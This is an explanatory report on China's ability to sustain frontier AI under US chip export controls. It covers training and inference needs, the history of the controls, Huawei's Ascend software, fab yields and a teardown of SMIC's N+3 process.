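# Can China sustain frontier AI without leading-edge chips? Chipmaking limits, sanctions evasion and smuggling

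## What frontier AI needs from chips, and what China may not buy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies build and run these models on AI accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known are made by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators, or the machines that make them, to China. Japan and the Netherlands, home to much of the chipmaking equipment industry, have aligned some of their own export controls with the American ones.

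In 2014, the Chinese government set a goal of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The controls later made that goal urgent. Chinese AI companies now need domestic accelerators, foreign ones that the rules still allow, or a way around the rules.

### Training and inference

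A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, accelerators run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error in its outputs, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this a very large number of times. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, according to the research group Epoch AI, and they have to exchange results repeatedly. At that scale, arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data, so a cluster delivers only a fraction of the performance listed on its chips' data sheets.

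Inference, or running the finished model for users, has two stages. In prefill, the accelerator processes the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it must reread the weights and read stored results from the text so far.

Decode speed therefore depends mainly on memory speed. Suppose an accelerator holds 100 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token. If its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, it can read the weights 40 times a second, so each user gets at most 40 tokens per second. At 1.6 terabytes per second, the limit is 16. The Ascend 950, the 2026 accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, comes in two versions with these memory speeds and the same arithmetic units. An operator can serve many users with each read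 of the weights, which lowers the cost per user but doesn't raise any user's maximum speed.

Large models also do not fit on one chip. One trillion weights at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the larger version of the Ascend 950 holds 144. At least seven chips must share such a model and pass data to each other for every token, so fast links matter in serving as well as in training. Each of the 72 accelerators in Nvidia's current racks can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 100 outside it.

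### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers design an accelerator's circuits with specialised software and send the files to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In TSMC's fabs, or chip factories, lithography machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the most advanced models. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, has a name such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". These names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number generally means more transistors per square millimetre.

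The fab makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies vertically. TSMC then packages the logic and memory side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine copper connections. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in this way. The finished packages go into servers, which are mounted in racks in a data centre.

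China has a company at almost every step.

| Step | Outside China | Inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | None in commercial production |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu and other assembly firms |
| Linked system | Nvidia NVL72 (72 chips) | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (384 chips) |

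SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print its finest layers with DUV machines in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Huawei's chips are also not necessarily made in China. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC logic dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025. Such chips have to be included in estimates of what China owns but excluded from estimates of what it can make.

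### Two units for counting chips

Chips differ so much in strength that a bare count of them means little. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), defined the measure that US export rules now use, total processing performance (TPP). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

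MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. The formula includes it because many accelerators do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

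Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800 set by BIS. Using the 16-bit figure of 989 trillion gives nearly the same TPP. The formula uses the speed for ordinary ("dense") calculations. Data sheets often list a higher speed, which applies only when a chip can skip zeros in the data.

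Analysts measure whole stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. The 950DT, the better version of the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as half an H100-equivalent. A stock of 100,000 would count as roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, so they can overstate or understate a chip's real performance. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their scores suggest, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. But the scores may understate how well the chips handle decode. The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100, so in work limited by that bandwidth it could come much closer to a whole H100 than to half of one. The cheaper 950PR has exactly the same score as the 950DT but less than half the bandwidth.

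### The controls from 2019 to January 2025

The first barrier came when ASML's licence to export an EUV system to China expired on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch government did not renew it, according to eeNews Analog's *China warns Netherlands over blocked ASML export*, which named SMIC as the likely buyer. Washington had no direct way to stop the sale. It could require a licence for a foreign product only if American parts made up more than 25% of its value, and a Commerce Department audit had found that the machine fell below that threshold, according to one source in Reuters's *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister. Without the licence, China's chipmakers have since had to work without EUV, the most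 direct route to the smallest transistors.

American rules at that time worked mostly through the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Huawei was on the list, and in 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips made for it anywhere in the world with American technology, software or equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. TSMC relies on such equipment, so Huawei could no longer lawfully order its advanced chips there without a licence.

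In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip export controls from named Chinese firms to the whole country. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. BIS would presume denial for most applications, but would review case by case those for Chinese plants owned by companies from the United States and certain partner countries. China could no longer freely buy Nvidia's A100 and H100, or many of the American tools it would need to make a substitute.

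However, the definition of a controlled chip depended partly on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia cut that speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the definition, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET explains, and the controls now covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 comes under the strictest category if its density reaches 5.92. At a TPP of exactly 1,600, that includes any chip with a logic die of about 270 square millimetres or less, which makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several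 small ones. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries to hinder diversion, the sending of controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one.

Memory remained available for another year, so a Chinese designer could have its logic dies made at home and buy the HBM from South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed that channel, with compliance due by 31 December 2024. It applies to HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The law firm Covington notes in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) that stacks made outside the United States can also fall under it. The rule also added more chipmaking tools to the controls.

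The January 2025 rule addressed customers who deceive foundries. A foundry knows which process node it uses but may not know how powerful the finished product will be, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design and the customer can have another company do the packaging. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the risk of false declarations was "not hypothetical" and described persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. Foundries and packaging firms can no longer take a customer's word for a chip's performance and must presume that a logic chip from the 16/14 nm generation or a newer one is a controlled accelerator. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted company packages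 the chip and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

Washington has since permitted sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but in November 2026 it restricted the renting of computing power abroad, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The controls have always left China able to buy some chip technology. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that China could still buy equipment for older process nodes, many materials and, under licence, some advanced chips. CXMT was not then on the Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

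### Three tests of "sustaining" frontier AI

China could pass one of the following tests and fail another, because they depend on different things.

To train a model near the frontier, one company must link many good accelerators for a few months. For illustration, 50,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations (50,000 × 1.979 quadrillion operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). If poor links or software held the cluster to 20% of peak, the same run would need 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish in the same time. A country with a modest total stock of chips can still manage this if it concentrates them in a few companies, so a few large smuggled or rented clusters could determine whether it succeeds.

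Serving a model to very many users takes a larger supply of chips, for as long as people use the model. The number needed rises with the number of users and the length of the answers. The chips do not all have to be in one place, because each copy of the model needs only a limited group of closely linked accelerators. Chips with weak arithmetic and fast memory are useful for decode. The difficulty is having enough chips in total, since a company cannot train its next model on accelerators that are in use for serving.

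To stay near the frontier, China needs a supply of compute that grows about as fast as the frontier's, whether the chips come from its own fabs or from abroad. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the compute behind the best models triples every year while China's doubles. If the two started level, China would have two-thirds of the frontier's compute after one year and about 30% after three. Success in one year is therefore weak evidence about the next. A stockpile of foreign chips or memory can support a training run, but it will run out.

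## Why chips are harder to replace than electricity or software

Frontier AI takes electricity, software and chips, and a chip needs both a design and a factory that can make it. Inputs are hard to replace when few suppliers sell them, when much of the knowledge behind them is unwritten, when a substitute takes long to build, and when money alone cannot buy them. The table gives a rough assessment of these factors for China.

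| Input | Suppliers | Unwritten knowledge | Time to build a substitute | Can money alone buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Many | Little | Months to a few years | Yes |
| AI methods | Many, often free | Some | Months | Mostly |
| Programming layer for the chips | Nvidia, far ahead of the rest | Some | Several years; Huawei began by 2019 | Mostly, given time |
| Chip design software | Three large companies | A fair amount | Several years | Partly |
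| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with SMIC behind | A great deal | A decade or more | No |

### Electricity

China added 543 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to official figures in The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most in a year since 2002. US developers planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

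The two totals behind the ten-to-one ratio count slightly different things. The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, and leaves out rooftop solar, which the Chinese total includes. Most of China's new capacity is also solar, which produces nothing at night, or wind, which produces nothing in still air. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Xinhua reported that the average Chinese plant produced the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power, which is 36% of the year. On those figures, wind and solar plants deliver about a sixth of their rated capacity (0.36 × 22 / 47.3), so the 434 GW added in 2025 should supply roughly the same amount of electricity as 70 GW running continuously.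 By comparison, Alibaba's long-term target for its data centres is 20 GW.

American data centres are short of power for reasons that predate AI. Electricity demand barely grew for about fifteen years, and utilities stopped building for growth. A developer may now wait years for a grid connection while the utility studies the effect on its network and seeks permits for new lines. Developers usually avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but turbine makers have long order books. China's state-owned grid companies plan lines and power stations together and build ahead of demand. Chinese plants ran for an average of 312 fewer hours in 2025, which may indicate some spare capacity, though part of the fall comes from the growing share of solar.

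American companies also hit the power limit because they can buy enough chips to reach it, while Chinese companies tend to run out of chips first. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November 2026 that the company might lower its 20 GW target. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting, links the expected slowdown in Chinese AI investment to a shortage of domestic chips. Spare electricity helps a little with that shortage because it makes it easier to run Huawei's clusters, which draw a lot of power.

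### Methods and the programming layer

Much of a lab's knowledge about building models consists of ideas, such as how to arrange the layers of a network, how to schedule a training run, and which data to use. A researcher can describe such an idea in a paper, and another lab can try it on a small model within weeks. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can study the architecture and train the model further. Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that the papers left out, and some labs learn from the outputs of competitors' models.

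Training methods developed on one brand of hardware can be used on another. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, cites a paper on Megatron Core, Nvidia's own training library. DeepSeek releases much of its work for free, which has puzzled observers of Chinese AI, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The leading American labs publish less than they used to, which probably delays competitors by some months. A government would have to control publication and hiring to stop these methods from spreading altogether.

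The software layer between a model and its chip spreads less easily. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, using commands like "multiply these two tables of numbers". On Nvidia hardware, the CUDA platform runs each command using libraries of kernels, which are small programs that each do one operation very fast. A kernel's programmer decides how to cut the tables into pieces that fit the chip's internal memory and when to fetch the next piece, so that the arithmetic units stay busy. Those choices depend on the chip, so programmers must redo much of the work for another maker's hardware.

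Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006. Rival platforms from AMD and Intel have failed to win over many developers, as The Daily Upside's *DeepSeek, Huawei Challenge the Software Powering Nvidia's AI Dominance* recounts, and neither company had export controls to contend with. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2019. Huawei pairs it with MindSpore, a framework that does the job of PyTorch, according to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*

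Estimates of the work needed to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips vary with the model. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển*, relaying an August 2026 report in the South China Morning Post, quotes a developer in Shanghai who expected the move to add at least 50% to the team's time and costs. An engineer in Beijing thought that training a DeepSeek model on Ascend would take two or three engineers an extra month, because tools for it already exist. For a new model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the engineer estimated that it would take about ten engineers more than six months. That delay would matter in a fast-moving field, but the labor, about 60 engineer-months or more, would be a small expense for a company that buys thousands of accelerators.

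The bigger risk is that a training run fails. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, regulators encouraged it to train the successor on Ascend chips. It could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the same report, lists the problems as unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of Huawei's CANN software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Chinese developers' wider reliance on Western hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had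 trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. It attributes this mainly to China's inability to make enough chips, with software as a further obstacle.

Even inference could still be laborious in 2026. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes setting up a large language model and a model that handles images on 16 Ascend 910 cards. Both eventually ran correctly, but only after the team patched the source code twelve times, switched off several features that would have made the models faster, and built extra software to cope with recurring device faults. The team judged the hardware capable and the engineering effort the main burden.

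Huawei and its customers have since fixed many of the software's problems. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would make CANN open source, which would let outside developers find and repair faults, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Wccftech, citing Reuters, reports that the Ascend 950PR is more compatible with CUDA than earlier chips. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of two of its libraries. One does matrix multiplication, and the other moves data between chips in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. The matrix library uses the same programming interface as DeepSeek's Nvidia version, so developers can keep much of their existing code, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source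 AI tools* reports that both libraries require the Ascend 950 series and that few developers had adopted them. In December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, and two hours of measurements from live use.

Training has moved more slowly, though the record is much better than in 2025:

- China Telecom's AI institute trained its TeleChat3-MoE models entirely on Ascend, and *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes nearly linear scaling across thousands of chips.
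- A Huawei-led team post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government, whose statement James (2026) covers in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adapts a model that already exists, and usually takes far less compute than the first run.
- The delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, also with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 50,000 domestic accelerators. It did not name the supplier.
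- China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, after redesigning the architecture to suit them, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*.

Those 8,192 chips equal about 6,200 H100s in peak 16-bit speed. If Meituan's account is right, LongCat-2.0 is the better evidence that China can do very large runs on its own chips. But Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Huawei says DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version of V4. That doesn't establish what DeepSeek used for the rest.

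DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks the software problem is nearly over. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, Liang called chip supply the only remaining problem and predicted that Chinese chips would prove usable within a year, UDN's *DeepSeek內部交流會談話曝光 梁文鋒直指輝達「護城河正快速瓦解」* reports. Part of the reasoning, according to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, is that AI can now write the missing code. Liang was speaking to investors and works closely with Huawei, so we should expect some optimism. But the argument about code is good, because kernels are text, a computer can test them automatically, and one good kernel serves every owner of the same chip. CUDA now looks like a shrinking source of expense and delay for China.

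### Chip design

An accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers write code describing what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software translates that code into logic gates, places them on the die, routes the wires and checks that signals arrive on time. It also checks the layout against the process design kit, a set of rules and electrical measurements for the fab's manufacturing process. An error that these checks miss may delay the chip by months.

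Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a US-based unit of Germany's Siemens, sell most of the world's EDA software. They have worked with foundries for decades to adjust their tools to each new manufacturing process, so a newcomer has to catch up on measurements as well as code.

Washington has used this position twice. It restricted tools for advanced chips in 2022 and imposed much broader limits in 2025, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Washington lifted the broader limits in less than two months, as part of a trade deal tied to rare earths. The episode was too short to show how Chinese designers would cope with a lasting ban.

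Huawei is a better test because the ban on it lasted. The United States cut the company off from much American technology, including software, in 2019, and a secret backup project led by He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, became central to its survival, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Since 2023, after losing access to the Western tools, Huawei has shipped four phone processors made by SMIC: the Kirin 9000s, 9010, 9020 and 9030. These show that Huawei can design complicated chips without its former suppliers, though they don't prove that it used Chinese tools for every step, because a ban on new licences doesn't remove software a company already has.

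The results trail the best designs. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the fastest core of the Kirin 9030 does roughly as much work per clock cycle as a 2021 design from the British company Arm. They also found only one library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build larger ones, whereas TSMC offers a dense library and a fast one for its comparable process. They suspect that SMIC's smaller customer base and China's less developed design tools explain this. A few years' lag in design makes a chip slower or makes it use more power, but Huawei can still sell it. And because design tools are software, every designer in the country can have a copy once a Chinese tool works.

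### Fabrication

Unlike software, chips can't be copied for free. An advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months. Machines deposit a film, coat it with light-sensitive resist, print a pattern, etch it, clean the wafer, measure it and repeat this for the next layer. Each step has its own settings for temperature, pressure, gas flow and time.

Suppose making a chip takes 500 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. The share of chips that work would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If each step succeeded 99.5% of the time, the share would be 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. Multi-patterning lowers the share by adding steps. With 600 steps at 99.9% each, about 55% of chips would work.

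The average success rate of each step can also be calculated from the final yield. Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields at 7 nm of below 50% for SMIC and about 90% for TSMC. For a 500-step process, a 50% yield means an average success rate of 99.86% per step, and a 90% yield means 99.98%. Both rates are close to 100%, but SMIC's steps would fail about seven times as often as TSMC's.

Real steps vary in reliability and are not independent, so this arithmetic has limits. A fab can strip and redo a badly printed layer of resist, and a designer can rescue some chips by switching off faulty parts. Large dies are also more likely to contain defects than small ones. Most importantly, a few bad steps can account for most of the lost yield. If 495 steps succeed 99.99% of the time and five succeed only 90% of the time, the yield is 56%. Fixing those five raises it to about 95%.

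Finding faults is the hard part, and engineers learn to do it by running the fab. A film that is slightly too thick may pass its own inspection, then spoil the focus of an exposure several layers later. The electrical test that reveals the fault may come weeks after that. Engineers have to process many wafers, compare the good with the bad, change a setting and wait for the next results. Over the years they learn which machines drift after cleaning and which warnings they can ignore. Little of this knowledge is in manuals, and some of it applies to only one machine.

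Even experts put little trust in written recipes for making chips. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel has built new fabs to match the original down to small details of equipment and piping, because its engineers could not be sure which differences would matter. Money does not remove the problem. Intel brought its 10 nm process to volume production about three years late, despite having ample funds and access to every machine on the market.

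China's technology companies now have the money to buy more domestic chips than domestic fabs can make. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia products in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, Freedom Bunker reports. But SMIC can expand only so fast, and observers expect Tencent's total AI spending to fall below its 2026 level.

### The comparison with solar panels, batteries and trains

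People who expect China to succeed anyway point out that foreigners once led in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail too. Batteries are the most relevant example, because making them also depends on yield and unwritten skill. Chinese companies had already developed that skill, and the Swedish company Northvolt could not acquire it by raising some $15 billion and buying Chinese equipment. Northvolt failed to make enough good cells and filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

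But they learned it with foreign help. Chinese solar companies began in the 2000s with production lines from German, Swiss and American equipment makers. CATL, the largest battery maker, grew out of a company owned by Japan's TDK. China bought its first high-speed trains from Siemens, Kawasaki and others under contracts that required the sellers to transfer technology. The controls forbid many such sales and much of the teaching for advanced chips. Those earlier products also tolerate flaws better than chips do. A solar cell with a small flaw still generates electricity, and engineers can repair a train.

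The list also leaves out China's harder cases. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from the French-American company CFM, even though China had worked on jet engines for many years. Like chips, jet engines demand extreme precision and long experience, and foreign makers guard the manufacturing knowledge closely.

Still, China already had a chip industry when the controls came. SMIC was founded in 2000 and filled its fabs with foreign machines. Liang Mong-song, its co-chief executive since 2017, had worked at both TSMC and Samsung. The controls have since given SMIC a large home market with few foreign competitors, which the solar and battery makers also had. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC is already on its third generation of 7 nm technology, about four years after their firm first reported that it was shipping 7 nm chips. The successes in other industries therefore make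 steady progress in chips likely, but they are weak evidence of how soon China could catch up with a frontier that keeps moving.

SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese chipmaker, at the government's direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner. This is an early test of how much unwritten knowledge matters. If it matters as much as the experience of Intel and Northvolt suggests, Hua Hong will have poor yields for a long time, even with SMIC's recipes. Good yields early on would mean that the knowledge is easier to transfer than most people in the industry believe, at least between fabs that want to share it.

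## How small China's best transistors are

SMIC calls its newest process N+3. SemiAnalysis classes it as third-generation 7 nm, while some industry observers guessed 5 nm before anyone had opened a chip. A laboratory can settle most of the disagreement by buying a phone with an N+3 processor, taking out the chip and measuring its features.

### Measuring a process

In chips of this class, current flows through fins, which are thin upright ridges of silicon. A gate lies across the fins like a saddle and switches the current on or off. Layers of metal wire above connect the transistors. Fins, gates and wires repeat at regular intervals, and the distance from the centre of one to the centre of the next is called the pitch.

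To measure pitches, a laboratory cuts thin slices through the die, some across the fins and some across the gates, and photographs them with an electron microscope. TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for paying clients. Its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* covers the fins, the gates, every metal layer and the vertical connections between layers. The report also reconstructs the set of masks, the patterned plates that shape the light at each printing step.

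Density follows mainly from two of these measurements. The standard cells in a library share one height, and each is a whole number of gate pitches wide, so a cell's area depends on gate pitch times cell height. A NAND gate, one of the simplest cells, has four transistors and is typically three gate pitches wide. N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which gives:

4 / (3 × 57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 103 million transistors per mm²

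More complicated cells pack their transistors a little tighter, so Ahmad and Wagner use a common weighted average of 60% NAND gate and 40% flip-flop (a larger cell that stores one bit). This gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, which is the density the process allows. Real chips have different densities because they also contain memory blocks, input and output circuits and empty space.

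To assess how fast the transistors switch and how much power they use, testers run standard programs on the working phone and record its score and power draw. Measurements of the transistors' shape can't show either.

### What light can print

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on three numbers:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, or the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. In air it can't exceed 1. Immersion machines raise it to 1.35 by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer, because light leaving the lens bends less on entering water than on entering air. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the illumination and the quality of the resist,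 and engineers lower it with more effort.

For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot go below 0.25. The lines on the mask split the light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to form an image of the lines. At a k1 of 0.25, the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. If the lines are any finer, one beam misses the lens, and uniform light reaches the wafer instead of an image of the lines.

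In practice fabs stay a little above the floor. With k1 at 0.28, an immersion DUV machine reaches:

0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Most EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33, because they focus with mirrors instead of lenses, but the wavelength is so short that they still do far better. With an easier k1 of 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

Doubling these gives the finest pitches, about 80 nm for DUV and 26 nm for EUV. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in the fifth to seventh metal layers of the Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone processor in which SMIC introduced N+3. This is as expected if SMIC prints those layers in single DUV exposures at close to the limit. But the lowest metal layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, and the fins are about as close together.

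### Double and quadruple patterning

One way past the limit is to print half the lines, etch them, shift the pattern slightly and print the other half. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes SMIC's process in these terms, with up to four exposures for a layer. The cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 point to a different method for the tightest layers, one that multiplies lines without printing them again. For the fins, it would work like this:

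1. The fab prints parallel ridges of a temporary material with a pitch of 128 nm, which DUV manages easily.
2. It deposits a thin film of even thickness over everything.
3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from all the flat surfaces. Film remains on both side walls of each ridge.
4. It removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was, and the pitch is 64 nm.
5. It etches this pattern into a second temporary layer, which produces new ridges 64 nm apart.
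6. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the new ridges. The pitch is now 32 nm, and the fab etches the pattern into the silicon to form the fins.

The first four steps make up double patterning, and all six make up quadruple patterning. The fab removed the ridges, so Ahmad and Wagner couldn't see them under a microscope and had to infer the 128 nm starting pattern. The fins in the processor cores alone would also have fitted a more unusual scheme that mixed pitches of 110 and 120 nm. Ahmad and Wagner used fins in a block of on-chip memory to rule that scheme out. The cores and the memory should share one grid, and only the 128 nm pattern explained the fins in both.

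With this method, errors in thickness become errors in position. In step 4, the distance between the two walls left by one ridge equals the width of the ridge plus the thickness of the film. That sum must be exactly 64 nm for the walls to be evenly spaced. If the ridges are 2 nm too wide, the distances between walls alternate between 66 and 62 nm, and the second round adds more errors. The wires in the lowest metal layer of the Kirin 9030 alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as a sign of quadruple patterning.

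The formula also explains why SMIC needed the second round there. To reach a pitch of 32.5 nm with double patterning, SMIC would have to print ridges 65 nm apart, which would take a k1 of 0.23, below the floor. The next two metal layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, so their ridges are 76 and 80 nm apart. Printing those takes a k1 of 0.27 and 0.28, so double patterning is just enough.

To turn long parallel lines into a circuit, the fab has to cut them into segments and connect them to the layers above and below. Every cut or connection needs another precisely aligned exposure. The gaps between the narrowest wires are only about 10 nm wide. According to heise online, the ASML machine that China is still allowed to buy aligns patterns to within 1.6 nm, and ASML's newest DUV model to less than 1 nm. An error of 1.6 nm is about a sixth of the gap. An EUV machine could print the whole 32.5 nm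 layer in one exposure, with fewer chances for misalignment.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

To isolate the effect of export controls, Ahmad and Wagner chose MediaTek's Helio G99 for comparison, a processor for phones that cost around $100, because TSMC makes it on N6. N6 also grew out of a 7 nm process, but TSMC could use any machine on the market, including EUV. The Kirin die measures about 140 mm² and the G99 only 29 mm², but die size doesn't affect the pitches.

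| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Smallest metal pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's process. Their gate pitches are equal, so the whole advantage comes from N+3's shorter cells. The ratio of cell heights (240 / 228) and the ratio of densities (113.4 / 107.7) are both 1.053. SMIC's smallest metal pitch is 19% tighter than TSMC's, but this adds little density by itself. Its main benefit is that more wires fit into a shorter cell.

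SMIC shortened the cells partly by moving the contact to each gate. In N6, this contact sits beside the fins, on a strip of the cell that holds nothing else. In N+3, it sits directly above the fins, over the working part of the transistor, so the cell doesn't need the strip. The fab has to place the contact very accurately, because the contacts to the two ends of the transistor are only nanometres away.

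Both processes also save height by using two fins per transistor, while the first generation of chips with finned transistors used three or four. Fewer fins carry less current, so a two-fin transistor takes longer to switch the wires attached to it. TSMC's fast library uses three fins per transistor. Ahmad and Wagner found only a two-fin library in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core, but their cuts sampled only a small part of the chip.

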